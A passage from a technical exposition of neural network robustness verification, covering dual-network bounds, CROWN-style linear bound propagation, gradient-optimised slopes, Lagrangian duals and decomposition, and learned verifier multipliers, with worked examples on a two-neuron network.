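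At the input, if $\hat{\nu}^{(0)}_j$ is positive, $\xi^+_j$ takes its value, and if it is negative, $\xi^-_j$ takes its magnitude. Every constraint now has a weight, every inequality's weight is non-negative, and every equation of the equality test holds. This holds for any choice of the $\alpha$ values, so the pass always produces a dual feasible point. A published certificate need only list the $\alpha$ values and the pre-activation bounds, because anyone can rerun the pass to recover the other weights.

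Ordinary backpropagation at a given input also multiplies by the transposed weight matrices. Between these multiplications, it multiplies by 1 for each neuron that is on and by 0 for each that is off. The dual network does the same for stable neurons, but for an unstable neuron it multiplies by $k$ or $\alpha$, depending on the sign of $\hat{\nu}$.

The pass never puts weight on both the long side of a triangle and one of its other sides, although the dual program allows this. Wong and Kolter argue that this is not needed for an optimal solution. Adding the long side to $z \ge 0$ gives $s \ge l$, and adding it to $z \ge s$ gives $s \le u$, so weighting both sides only adds the pre-activation bounds as constraints. If those bounds follow from the constraints of earlier layers, as interval bounds do, we can use the earlier constraints directly. In that case, the best choice of $\alpha$ gives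 the optimum of the linear program.

### The bound, term by term

Multiplying the right-hand sides by their weights and adding them up gives the bound in closed form:

$$p^\star \;\le\; d + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (\nu^{(i)})^\top b^{(i)} + (\hat{\nu}^{(0)})^\top \hat{x} + \varepsilon\,\|\hat{\nu}^{(0)}\|_1 + \sum_{j \text{ unstable}} (-l_j)\,[\nu_j]_+ .$$

Here $[\nu_j]_+$ means $\max(0, \nu_j)$, and the 1-norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values.

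The terms before the 1-norm are the value at $\hat{x}$ of a simplified network, in which each unstable ReLU multiplies its input by $k$ or $\alpha$. This network is linear in $x$, with coefficients $\hat{\nu}^{(0)}$.

The term $\varepsilon\|\hat{\nu}^{(0)}\|_1$ covers the allowed changes to the input. Changing coordinate $j$ by at most $\varepsilon$ raises the linear function by at most $\varepsilon|\hat{\nu}^{(0)}_j|$, and an attacker can push every coordinate in its worst direction at once, so the increases add up. If each coordinate has its own limits, the upper bound uses the upper limit where the coefficient is positive and the lower limit where it is negative. Li and colleagues compute a lower bound, so they use the opposite limits. If the specification instead limits the $p$-norm of the change, the $q$-norm replaces the 1-norm, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

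The last sum comes from the triangles. The long side of each triangle passes $-kl$ above the origin, and multiplying this offset by the weight $\lambda = \hat{\nu}$ gives $-l\nu$. Neurons with negative $\hat{\nu}$ add nothing, because both lower sides pass through the origin. If no neuron is unstable, the sum is empty, $\hat{\nu}^{(0)}$ is the gradient of the objective, and the bound is exact.

The sum has a separate term for each neuron, so it also shows which neurons might be making the bound loose. Verifiers that split neurons into cases use such terms to guess which split will help most. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to specifications that compare two runs of the same network.

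### The small network in both directions

In the small network, $\hat{x} = (0, 0)$, $\varepsilon = 1$, there are no biases, and both neurons have $l = -2$, $u = 2$ and $k = \tfrac12$. The output is $f = z_1 + z_2$, so the pass for an upper bound starts with $\hat{\nu} = (1, 1)$. Both entries are positive, so $\nu = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Going back through $s_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $s_2 = x_1 - x_2$ gives

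$$\hat{\nu}^{(0)} = \tfrac12 (1, 1) + \tfrac12 (1, -1) = (1, 0).$$

The 1-norm contributes 1 and each triangle contributes $2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1$, so $f \le 3$. The weights are the same as in the last section's certificate, and they do not depend on $\alpha$.

For a lower bound on $f$, we maximise $-f$. Now $\hat{\nu} = (-1, -1)$, both neurons need their lower sides, and $\nu = (-\alpha_1, -\alpha_2)$. Hence

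$$\hat{\nu}^{(0)} = \big({-(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)},\; {-(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)}\big).$$

The triangles contribute nothing, so the bound is

$$-f \;\le\; (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2) + |\alpha_1 - \alpha_2| = 2\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2), \qquad \text{that is,} \quad f \ge -2\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2).$$

With both slopes at 1, the pass proves $f \ge -2$. With both at $\tfrac12$, it proves $f \ge -1$, and with both at 0 it proves $f \ge 0$, which is the true minimum. All three bounds are valid, but if the specification is that $f$ is never negative, only the last one verifies it.

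### Bounds for the hidden neurons

So far we have taken the pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$ as given, but the same pass can compute them. To bound the input $s_j$ of a hidden neuron, we cut the network off at that neuron and treat $s_j$ as the output. Starting the pass with weight 1 gives $u_j$, and starting it with weight −1 gives $-l_j$.

The bounds have to be computed layer by layer, starting from the input. No ReLU comes before the first layer, so the bounds for each of its neurons are $w^\top \hat{x} + b \pm \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $w$ is the neuron's row of weights. Interval arithmetic gives the same bounds. They determine the triangles of the first layer, which the passes for the second layer need, and so on up to the output. The certificate for a deep network is therefore an ordered chain of bounds, and a checker has to verify them in the same order.

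Suppose the small network feeds another neuron with input $s_3 = f - 3.5$. Interval arithmetic gives $f \le 4$ and hence $s_3 \le 0.5$, so the neuron counts as unstable and needs a triangle. The backward pass gives $f \le 3$ and hence $s_3 \le -0.5$, so the neuron is always off and contributes nothing to later bounds. Interval arithmetic is sometimes tighter. Here it gives $f \ge 0$, while the backward pass with slopes of $\tfrac12$ gives only $f \ge -1$. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

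The difference can be very large in deep networks. For Wong and Kolter's random network from the first section, the layer-by-layer intervals were over 600 times too wide for both outputs, while the convex region from the relaxation followed the true set of outputs closely. That region became much looser when they raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.25, because larger changes make more neurons unstable. They warn against reading too much into experiments on random networks.

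### What the chain costs

A single backward pass through $L$ layers of $n$ neurons takes about $Ln^2$ multiplications. The chain needs passes for every hidden neuron to compute the pre-activation bounds. Each of the $n$ neurons in layer $i$ needs a pass through $i$ layers, so layer $i$ takes about $in^3$ multiplications, and the total over all layers is proportional to $L^2n^3$. This is about $Ln$ times as many multiplications as the final pass for the specification takes, or roughly 7,000 times as many for seven layers of 1,024 neurons.

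Wong and Kolter reduce the computation by fixing $\alpha = k$ for every unstable neuron. Each such neuron then multiplies $\hat{\nu}$ by $k$ whether $\hat{\nu}$ is positive or negative, so the whole pass is linear and each layer's rule is multiplication by a diagonal matrix. The bounds for different neurons, and the upper and lower bounds for one neuron, can therefore share the same matrix products, which their algorithm builds layer by layer from the input forward. The algorithm still needs one forward pass for every input coordinate and one for every unstable neuron, because the last sum in the bound depends on the sign of each $\nu_j$. In 2018 they judged this "completely infeasible" for images of the size in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

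Saving computation is a better reason to choose $\alpha = k$ than the one in the paper's appendix, which is that $k$ is the largest value that does not increase the neuron's own term in the bound. That term, $(-l)[\nu]_+$, is zero for every $\alpha$ in $[0, 1]$ when $\hat{\nu}$ is negative.

### Linear bound propagation is the same calculation

Many verifiers get their bounds without mentioning duality. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced one of the best known, CROWN. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines and then substitutes these lines into the output, starting from the last layer. For an unstable ReLU, the lines are

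$$\alpha s \;\le\; z \;\le\; k(s - l).$$

In the small network, substituting the upper line for both neurons gives $f \le x_1 + 2$, and substituting the lower lines gives

$$f \ge (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,x_1 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x_2 .$$

Taking the worst $x$ in the box gives $f \le 3$ and $f \ge -2\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$, the same bounds as before.

They agree because substitution adds up constraints. The lower line $z \ge \alpha s$ is $\alpha$ times the constraint $z \ge s$ plus $1 - \alpha$ times the constraint $z \ge 0$. When $z$ appears in the running bound with coefficient $\hat{\nu}$, replacing it by a line means adding $|\hat{\nu}|$ times that line's inequality. A positive coefficient requires the upper line and a negative one the lower line, as in the dual network. After the substitution, the coefficient of $s$ is $k\hat{\nu}$ or $\alpha\hat{\nu}$, which is $\nu$. The coefficients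 that CROWN carries backwards are therefore dual variables, and its final bound is the dual objective at a feasible point.

Salman, Yang and colleagues derived the general version of this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They bound each activation function with one line above and one below, then derive a backward recursion for the dual of this relaxation. With a free slope $\alpha$, the recursion is Wong and Kolter's algorithm. With $\alpha = k$, it gives Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues had derived by bounding the network directly, and with CROWN's choice of slopes it gives CROWN. DeepZ and DeepPoly come from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that tracks sets of possible values. Salman and colleagues note that DeepZ gives the same numbers as Fast-Lin, and DeepPoly the same as CROWN, although the implementations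 differ, for example because DeepZ and DeepPoly also account for rounding errors.

The description with lines extends easily to other activation functions. CROWN, for example, bounds tanh and sigmoid with tangents and chords. This description also gives a linear function of $x$ that bounds the output at each input, whereas the dual value is a single number for the whole box. The dual description shows, by weak duality, that none of these methods can give a better bound than the linear program with the same $l$ and $u$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes the triangle as a fundamental limit on every fast propagation-based verifier that existed at the time, then exceeds this limit with a tighter relaxation.

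### Rules for choosing the slope

Fast-Lin uses two parallel lines, so its lower line has slope $k$. CROWN uses the lower line that minimises the area between it and the ReLU. If that line has slope $\alpha$, the area is $\tfrac12 \alpha l^2$ to the left of zero and $\tfrac12(1-\alpha)u^2$ to the right. The total is linear in $\alpha$, so it is smallest at $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$. CROWN therefore sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise.

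Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules by the largest $\varepsilon$ that each could certify, averaged over 100 test images. Finding this $\varepsilon$ takes a binary search, because the pre-activation bounds depend on $\varepsilon$ and must be recomputed whenever it changes. CROWN raised the average from 0.00823 to 0.00997 on a four-layer network for handwritten digits, and from 0.00134 to 0.00169, a gain of 26%, on a seven-layer network for small colour photographs. CROWN took roughly twice as long, partly because its upper and lower bounds do not share one set of coefficients. For networks with over 10,000 neurons, it needed about a minute on one processor core.

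A smaller area does not guarantee a better bound, however. The area measures the error at one neuron, while the final bound also depends on how the slopes combine on the way to the input. The small network shows this with two true specifications, $f \ge 0$ and $f \ge x_1$. For the second, the pass gives

$$f - x_1 \;\ge\; -|\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1| - |\alpha_1 - \alpha_2| .$$

| Slope rule | $\alpha$ for both neurons | Lower bound on $f$ | Lower bound on $f - x_1$ |
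|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| Smallest area | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Best slope for each specification | 0 for $f$, ½ for $f - x_1$ | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons have $u = |l|$, so the two areas are equal and CROWN's rule breaks the tie by choosing 1. Choosing 0 for both would give the exact bound on $f$. For $f - x_1$, however, all four combinations of 0 and 1 give a bound of −1, and only $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = \tfrac12$ proves the specification. No fixed value of $\alpha$ is best for both specifications, even though the network and the input set are the same.

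### Optimising the slopes by gradient

Since every $\alpha$ in $[0, 1]$ gives a valid bound, a verifier can train the slopes to tighten it. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did this with the method now known as α-CROWN. Each step runs the backward pass, differentiates the bound with respect to every $\alpha$, moves the slopes a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and resets any slope that has left $[0, 1]$ to the nearest endpoint. The gradients come from the same automatic differentiation software used to train networks, and the computation runs on graphics processors.

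For the lower bound on $f$, we start with both slopes at $\tfrac12$. The bound on $-f$ is $(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2) + |\alpha_1 - \alpha_2|$, and its gradient is $(1, 1)$ if we take the derivative of the absolute value to be 0 at the tie. A step of size 0.3 lowers both slopes to 0.2 and improves the bound from $f \ge -1$ to $f \ge -0.4$. A second step would take the slopes to $-0.1$, so we clip them to 0, which gives $f \ge 0$. Each of these bounds is valid, so we could have stopped after any step.

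In deeper networks, the slopes of different layers multiply each other, and gradient steps may stop short of the best values. Xu and colleagues accept this because their procedure can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program. If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's optimum, except when a verifier splits a neuron into cases. Splitting adds a condition on $s$ that does not follow from earlier layers, and the basic pass has no weight for it.

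The method can also give a tighter bound than a linear program built from the initial bounds. The hidden neurons' bounds $l$ and $u$ come from backward passes with their own slopes, so the optimiser can tighten them along with the final bound. In a linear program, $l$ and $u$ must be constants, because making them variables would put products of variables into the constraints.

To see the effect, feed $f$ into a third neuron with $s_3 = f + \tfrac12$ and let the new output be $g = z_3 - f$. Since $f$ is never negative, the third neuron is always on and $g$ is always $\tfrac12$. With slopes of $\tfrac12$, however, the pass proves only $f \ge -1$, so $s_3$ has bounds $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac72$ and counts as unstable. Its long side is $z_3 \le \tfrac78(f + 1)$, and the linear program with these bounds has optimum $g = \tfrac78$, at $f = 0$. Lowering the slopes to 0 raises the lower bound on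 $s_3$ to $\tfrac12$. The triangle disappears, and the next pass proves $g \le \tfrac12$. (Interval arithmetic would also find $f \ge 0$ in this small case.)

This is consistent with weak duality because the new dual point belongs to a new linear program with smaller triangles, and its value is still no better than that program's optimum. In a case that Xu and colleagues plot over 200 gradient steps, the first linear program gave a much tighter bound than the pass with its initial slopes. The optimised pass soon gave a tighter bound than that linear program, and a second linear program, solved with the improved pre-activation bounds, was slightly tighter still.

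For this reason, the verifier α,β-CROWN did not use a linear programming solver to tighten bounds, according to its team's statement in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). However, in the version that *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out, every gradient step goes through all the layers again, so $T$ steps require $T$ full backward passes. DeepPoly is the special case with no steps. α,β-CROWN still runs α-CROWN first, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), and turns to branch and bound only if the optimised bound does not settle the specification.

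## What if any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound?

The dual network passes the equality test because each step of the backward pass solves for the weights that the test requires. If a single entry of $\nu$ is changed, the weighted constraints no longer add up to the objective, and the certificate proves nothing. Dvijotham and colleagues remove the equality test. They put multipliers on the network's equations, keep the activation functions unchanged, and add to the bound any terms the multipliers don't cancel. Any multipliers then give a valid bound, whether they come from an optimiser, a guess or another neural network.

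### The Lagrangian dual

Write $h$ for the activation function, which can now be a ReLU, a sigmoid, tanh or any other increasing function. Each hidden layer has two equations, $s^{(i)} = W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}$ and $z^{(i)} = h(s^{(i)})$. Give them multipliers $\mu^{(i)}$ and $\lambda^{(i)}$, with one entry of either sign for each neuron, and move the equations into the objective:

$$D(\mu, \lambda) = \max_{x, s, z} \; c^\top s^{(L)} + d + \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} (\mu^{(i)})^\top \big( W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)} - s^{(i)} \big) + \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} (\lambda^{(i)})^\top \big( h(s^{(i)}) - z^{(i)} \big).$$

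Here $s^{(L)}$ is shorthand for $W^{(L)} z^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}$. The maximum runs over all $x$ in $S$, all $s$ between the pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$, and all $z$ between $h(l)$ and $h(u)$. The variables no longer have to satisfy the equations, so they can take combinations of values that no run of the network produces. (Dvijotham and colleagues write the first bracket the other way round, so their $\mu$ has the opposite sign.)

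$D(\mu, \lambda) \ge p^\star$ for every choice of multipliers. When the network runs on its worst allowed input, the resulting values of $x$, $s$ and $z$ make every bracket zero, so the multipliers have no effect and the expression equals $p^\star$. These values also lie within their bounds, so the maximum, $D(\mu, \lambda)$, is at least $p^\star$.

As in the earlier certificates, the multipliers can have either sign because they belong to equations.

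Computing $D$ is easy because the maximum splits into small pieces. Set $\mu^{(L)} = c$ and $\hat{\mu}^{(i)} = (W^{(i+1)})^\top \mu^{(i+1)}$, and collect the terms that belong to each variable:

$$D(\mu, \lambda) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (\mu^{(i)})^\top b^{(i)} + \max_{x \in S} \, (\hat{\mu}^{(0)})^\top x + \sum_{j} \Big[ \max_{z_j} \, (\hat{\mu}_j - \lambda_j) z_j + \max_{s_j} \, \big( \lambda_j h(s_j) - \mu_j s_j \big) \Big].$$

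The last sum runs over all hidden neurons, and each maximum is over a single number, $z_j$. The best $z_j$ is its upper limit if $\hat{\mu}_j - \lambda_j$ is positive and its lower limit if negative.

For the input box, the maximum over $x$ is $(\hat{\mu}^{(0)})^\top \hat{x} + \varepsilon \|\hat{\mu}^{(0)}\|_1$, as in the dual network. The method works for any $S$ over which we can maximise a linear function, so $S$ does not have to be convex. If an attacker may change at most $m$ pixels, for example, the sum of the $m$ largest absolute values in $\hat{\mu}^{(0)}$ replaces the 1-norm. Dvijotham and colleagues also allow inputs that encode the spanning trees of a graph.

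### One neuron at a time

For a ReLU, the function $\lambda \max(0, s) - \mu s$ is a straight line on each side of zero. Its maximum over $[l, u]$ must therefore occur at $l$, $0$ or $u$, and for an unstable neuron it is

$$\max\big( {-\mu l}, \; 0, \; (\lambda - \mu) u \big).$$

For a stable neuron, the function is a single straight line, so comparing the two ends is enough.

For a sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, the maximum can also lie strictly between $l$ and $u$, where the derivative $\lambda \sigma(s)(1 - \sigma(s)) - \mu$ is zero. This requires $0 < \mu/\lambda \le \tfrac14$, and the solutions satisfy

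$$\sigma(s) = \tfrac12 \left( 1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4\mu/\lambda} \right).$$

We invert the sigmoid to get $s = \ln \tfrac{t}{1-t}$. We discard any solution outside $[l, u]$ and compare the function's values at the remaining solutions with its values at $l$ and $u$. The calculation for tanh is similar.

The multipliers can be arbitrary, but the computed value of this inner maximum must never be too low, or the proof fails. One formula in the paper would cause this error because its final expression leaves out the inverse sigmoid, although the text derives the solutions correctly. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = \tfrac{3}{16}$ and bounds of $\pm 2$, the true maximum is about 0.544, at $s = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The printed formula uses $s = 0.75$ instead and gives 0.539, so a program that followed it could report an invalid bound.

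The bound stays valid if a maximum is overestimated. When maximising $\lambda h(s) - \mu s$ over $[l, u]$ has no closed-form solution for an activation function $h$, Dvijotham and colleagues cut the interval into short pieces, maximise $\lambda h(s)$ and $-\mu s$ separately on each piece, and add the two maxima. This can only loosen the bound, and shorter pieces reduce the error.

### The small network with one multiplier

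In the small network, put the same multiplier $\mu$ on both equations for $s$, and set $\lambda = 1$ for both neurons so that the $z$ terms cancel. The equations contribute $\mu(x_1 + x_2) + \mu(x_1 - x_2) = 2\mu x_1$, and what remains is

$$D(\mu) = \max_{x} \, 2\mu x_1 + 2 \max_{-2 \le s \le 2} \big( \max(0, s) - \mu s \big) = 2|\mu| + 2\max(2\mu, \; 0, \; 2 - 2\mu).$$

| $\mu$ | Input term | Term for each neuron | Best $s$ | Bound on $f$ |
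|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ¼ | ½ | 1½ | 2 | 3.5 |
| ½ | 1 | 1 | −2 or 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 6 |

Setting $\mu = 0$ removes the equations and gives the interval bound. Setting $\mu = \tfrac12$, the weight both equations had in the earlier certificate, gives the linear program's bound. Setting $\mu = 1$ gives $f \le 6$, which is looser than the interval bound but still valid.

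### Why the triangle comes back

No value of $\mu$ gives a bound below 3, although the true maximum is 2 and the calculation uses the exact ReLU. When the $z$ terms cancel, each neuron's subproblem maximises a linear function of $(s, z)$ over the bent line. The bent line and the triangle have the same three corners, and a linear function reaches its maximum over either shape at a corner. The dual therefore gives the same value for both shapes.

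Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, minimising $D$ is equivalent to solving the dual of Ehlers's linear program with the same $l$ and $u$, so the best multipliers give exactly $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$. Salman and colleagues later extended this to other activation functions, where the convex hull of the function's graph between $l$ and $u$ replaces the triangle. For a sigmoid, this hull can have curved sides.

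*Provably Data-driven Lagrangian Relaxation for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) notes that Lagrangian duals often give tighter bounds than linear programs in other fields, for problems such as vehicle routing. *Bundle Network* (2025), which trains a network to update Lagrangian multipliers, states that the subproblem must be harder than a linear program for this to happen. Here each subproblem involves one neuron and is very easy. A subproblem that kept both neurons of the small network together with their shared inputs would give the exact answer of 2, but it would be the original verification problem.

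### Descending to a better bound

For fixed values of $x$, $s$ and $z$, the expression inside $D$ is linear in the multipliers. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so every local minimum of $D$ is global. $D$ has kinks, so Dvijotham and colleagues minimise it by subgradient descent. At a kink, this method uses the slope of any one of the linear functions that attain the maximum.

The derivative with respect to each multiplier is the value of its bracket. In the example, this is $2x_1 - s_1 - s_2$. At $\mu = \tfrac14$, the maximum occurs at $x_1 = 1$ and $s_1 = s_2 = 2$, so the derivative is −2. The network's equations require $s_1 + s_2 = 2x_1 = 2$, but in the solutions to the separate subproblems $s_1 + s_2 = 4$. Raising $\mu$ penalizes this mismatch in the objective. A step of size $\tfrac18$ moves $\mu$ to $\tfrac12$ and improves the bound from 3.5 to 3.

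Steps can also make the bound worse. A step of size $\tfrac38$ from the same point moves $\mu$ to 1, where the bound is 6. A step can even move away from the best point, $\mu = \tfrac12$. At that point $s = -2$ and $s = 2$ tie, and a solver that picks $-2$ for both neurons calculates a derivative of 6. A step of size $\tfrac18$ then moves $\mu$ to $-\tfrac14$, where the bound is 5.5. Solvers therefore shrink the step size over time and can keep the best bound found so far.

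Dvijotham and colleagues call the method "anytime" because we can interrupt it after any step and use the current multipliers as a certificate. If the specification is $f \le 3.5$, we can stop at $\mu = \tfrac14$. A verifier can also run a few steps for each hidden neuron to tighten its pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$, insert them into $D$, and continue with the output.

### Free multipliers and the dual network

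The dual network gives one choice of these multipliers, $\mu = \nu$ and $\lambda = \hat{\nu}$, which makes every $z$ term vanish. For an unstable neuron, the endpoints $l$ and $u$ both give $-l\nu$ if $\hat{\nu} \ge 0$, and the maximum is 0 if $\hat{\nu} < 0$. These are the terms of the closed-form bound from the last section, so $D$ gives the same number as the backward pass.

The search over free multipliers is convex, but the search over the slopes $\alpha$ is not. Dvijotham and colleagues present this as their main advantage over Wong and Kolter's formulation. However, each hidden neuron adds two free numbers, and a bad choice can make the bound arbitrarily loose. In the example, the bound is $6\mu$ for every $\mu \ge \tfrac12$. The backward pass gives $\mu = \tfrac12$ directly, whereas descent from zero has to reach it iteratively.

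The restriction to slopes loosens the bound less than it may seem to. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that once the intervals for a layer's neurons are fixed, for any linear function of that layer's ReLU outputs, some $\alpha$ gives the exact optimum over those intervals.

Leading tools such as α,β-CROWN still use the slopes, though Ladner and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN also uses an exact integer-programming solver for smaller networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses optimised slopes to verify systems controlled by neural networks.

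### The first experiments

Dvijotham and colleagues tested their dual mainly on networks with sigmoid and tanh activations, since for ReLU networks it gives the same optimum as the known linear program. Each problem consisted of one test image and one wrong class, and each method had 300 seconds to solve it. The dual gave an upper bound on the share of test images for which an attacker could cause an error, and a gradient-based attack gave a lower bound.

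For changes of up to about 2 of the 255 brightness levels, the two bounds were nearly equal. The comparison method, by Raghunathan and colleagues, used semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that needs more computation. It works only for networks with one hidden layer, and it gave useful bounds only for the smallest model, which had 20 hidden neurons.

The dual also gave nontrivial bounds for small colour photographs on a network trained to resist attacks, though the authors called that model's quality "rather poor". Wong and Kolter, like Raghunathan and colleagues, could certify much larger changes, about 26 brightness levels on handwritten digits, but only because they had trained their networks to make the bound tight.

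Two other experiments used the dual inside a larger calculation. In one, a network predicted from a software project's early activity whether it would exceed 40 commits within 250 days, and an attacker could alter the input features by up to 3% at each time step. The dual determined which predictions the attacker could force on each day, and dynamic programming then bounded how often the prediction could switch. In the other, an attacker divided a budget of changes between two digit images, and the dual bounded the error in the sum of the predicted digits. These 2018 results show that the method was flexible, but the networks were small by later standards.

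### Splitting the network into overlapping pieces

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, found a way to get tighter bounds from the same multipliers. They start from the linear program with triangles and make two copies of every hidden pre-activation $s$. The copy $s_A$ is the output of the linear layer before the neuron, and $s_B$ is the input to the neuron's triangle. Only the constraint $s_A = s_B$, which has multiplier $\mu$, links the pieces.

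Each neuron now has one subproblem in place of two. For an unstable neuron, it is

$$\max_{(s, z) \text{ in the triangle}} \hat{\mu} z - \mu s = \max\big( {-\mu l}, \; 0, \; (\hat{\mu} - \mu) u \big).$$

No $\lambda$ appears, because $s$ and $z$ stay together. The resulting bound is at least as tight as $D(\mu, \lambda)$ for every $\lambda$. To prove this, take the corner $(s, z)$ where the maximum occurs. It lies on the graph of the ReLU, so $z = h(s)$ and

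$$\hat{\mu} z - \mu s = (\hat{\mu} - \lambda) z + \big( \lambda h(s) - \mu s \big).$$

The earlier dual maximises the two terms on the right separately, so its total cannot be smaller. The same argument applies to a stable neuron. The two bounds agree when $\lambda = \hat{\mu}$, so the decomposition in effect uses the best $\lambda$ for each $\mu$.

In the small network, $\hat{\mu} = 1$, and the table above uses $\lambda = 1$. If we keep $\mu = \tfrac12$ but choose $\lambda = \tfrac12$, each neuron contributes 1 from its $z$ term and 1 from its $s$ term, so the bound is $1 + 2 \cdot 2 = 5$. The decomposition still gives 3.

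Both duals reach $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$ at their best multipliers, so the decomposition helps only when a solver stops before reaching them, as solvers usually do in practice. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as searching a smaller part of the same dual space, one that still contains the optimum.

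Bunel and colleagues built two solvers. Both can start from Wong and Kolter's dual point and so match its bound before taking a step. One uses subgradient steps. The other, a proximal method, adds a quadratic penalty for disagreement between the copies, which lets it calculate the best step size for each inner update with a formula. Both use the same matrix operations as ordinary forward and backward passes, so a graphics processor can handle hundreds of problems at once.

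They compared these solvers with Gurobi, a commercial solver, as the bounding step in a complete verifier that splits neurons into cases. They ran the verifier on three convolutional networks with small colour photographs as inputs, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 | 2,912 | 3,007 |
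| Dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 427 | 1,049 | 509 |
| Decomposition, subgradient | 377 | 920 | 390 |
| Decomposition, proximal | 369 | 891 | 385 |

On the deep network, Gurobi ran out of time on 54% of the properties and the proximal solver on 6.8%. Gurobi solved its problems one after another on one processor, while the dual solvers ran on a graphics card and handled 200 or 300 at a time. The paper reasonably argues that this parallelism is a large part of the method's advantage, but it also means that the comparison with Gurobi does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. That effect is clearer between the two duals, which used the same hardware and similar running times per bound. Subgradient steps on the decomposition reduced the average time by 12% to 23% in that comparison.

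In a separate test on single bounds, stopping Gurobi early made its results much worse without shortening the run comparably, because each iteration of its simplex algorithm takes so long. De Palma and colleagues later added a better rule for choosing which neurons to split, and reported average verification times up to 50 times shorter than those of earlier complete verifiers.

Small duals of this kind also appear inside newer verifiers. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses them to tighten pre-activation bounds when a linear inequality restricts the input. Suppose we consider only inputs of the small network with $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$. For any $\beta \ge 0$,

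$$s_1 \le \max_{x} \big( x_1 + x_2 + \beta (x_1 - x_2 - 1) \big) = |1 + \beta| + |1 - \beta| - \beta.$$

This function equals the old bound of 2 at $\beta = 0$ and the exact value of 1 at $\beta = 1$. The best $\beta$ always lies at zero or at a kink, so sorting the kinks finds it in about $n \log n$ steps for $n$ inputs. With several inequalities, the method optimises one multiplier at a time. On a graphics processor this optimisation took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi took more than 800 times as long even with a limit of ten iterations.

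### Multipliers from an untrusted source

Since every choice is valid, the multipliers do not have to come from an optimiser. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) train a second neural network to predict them. This verifier network takes the classifier's internal values for an image, along with the correct label, and outputs all the multipliers in one pass. The two networks are trained together, the verifier to tighten the bound and the classifier to label images correctly while keeping the bound low.

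We don't need to verify the verifier network, because the proof depends on the pre-activation bounds and the evaluation of $D$, which the verifier network does not affect. If it outputs $\mu = 0.4$ for the small network, we compute $D(0.4) = 3.2$ ourselves, which proves $f \le 3.5$. If a fault makes it output $\mu = -3$, we get the bound $f \le 22$, which is true but useless.

A neural network could do this even if the multipliers had to satisfy constraints, although the paper argues that it could not because its outputs are only approximate. For example, a network could predict the slopes $\alpha$, with its outputs clipped to $[0, 1]$, and the backward pass would turn them into a dual feasible point. *PGLearn* (2025), a toolkit for learning to solve power-grid problems, cites two 2024 papers in which models output dual feasible solutions to constrained convex problems. Free multipliers still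 make the task simpler, because the network's outputs need no correction to make them feasible.

On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the method certified that an attacker could cause errors on at most 4.44% of test images, compared with 5.82% for Wong and Kolter's training method. It matched their result after 6 minutes of training, while theirs took 5 hours on a slightly slower graphics card.

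It is less clear how much the predicted multipliers contributed. A baseline verifier network that always outputs zero, which gives interval bounds, had a certified error of 5.00% on digits, still better than Wong and Kolter's. On colour photographs, the certified error fell from 72.21% with zero multipliers to 70.79% with the simplest verifier network. But the error under the strongest attack fell by slightly more, so the gap between certified error and attack error did not shrink. Each variant trained its own classifier, and much of the gain seems to come from classifiers that are harder to attack, not from better multipliers.

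Recent work applies the same idea to other optimisation problems. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) trains networks to predict bounds for graphical models, which describe a probability distribution as a product of local factors. The predicted quantities shift value between factors without changing the total, so the bounds are valid whatever the network outputs. *Bundle Network* includes a case with inequality constraints, whose multipliers must not be negative, and changes the prediction step to output only non-negative values.

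*Provably Data-driven Lagrangian Relaxation for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* analyses how well learned multipliers carry over to new problems. For $r$ relaxed constraints and $N$ training examples, it proves an error bound proportional to $r^{1.5}/\sqrt{N}$ when the learned multipliers are used directly. When they are only the starting point for further optimisation, the error bound is proportional to $r/N$, which shrinks faster as $N$ grows. These errors concern the average tightness of the Lagrangian bounds. Each Lagrangian bound is valid by weak duality, regardless of how many examples the predictor was trained on or whether the new problem resembles them.

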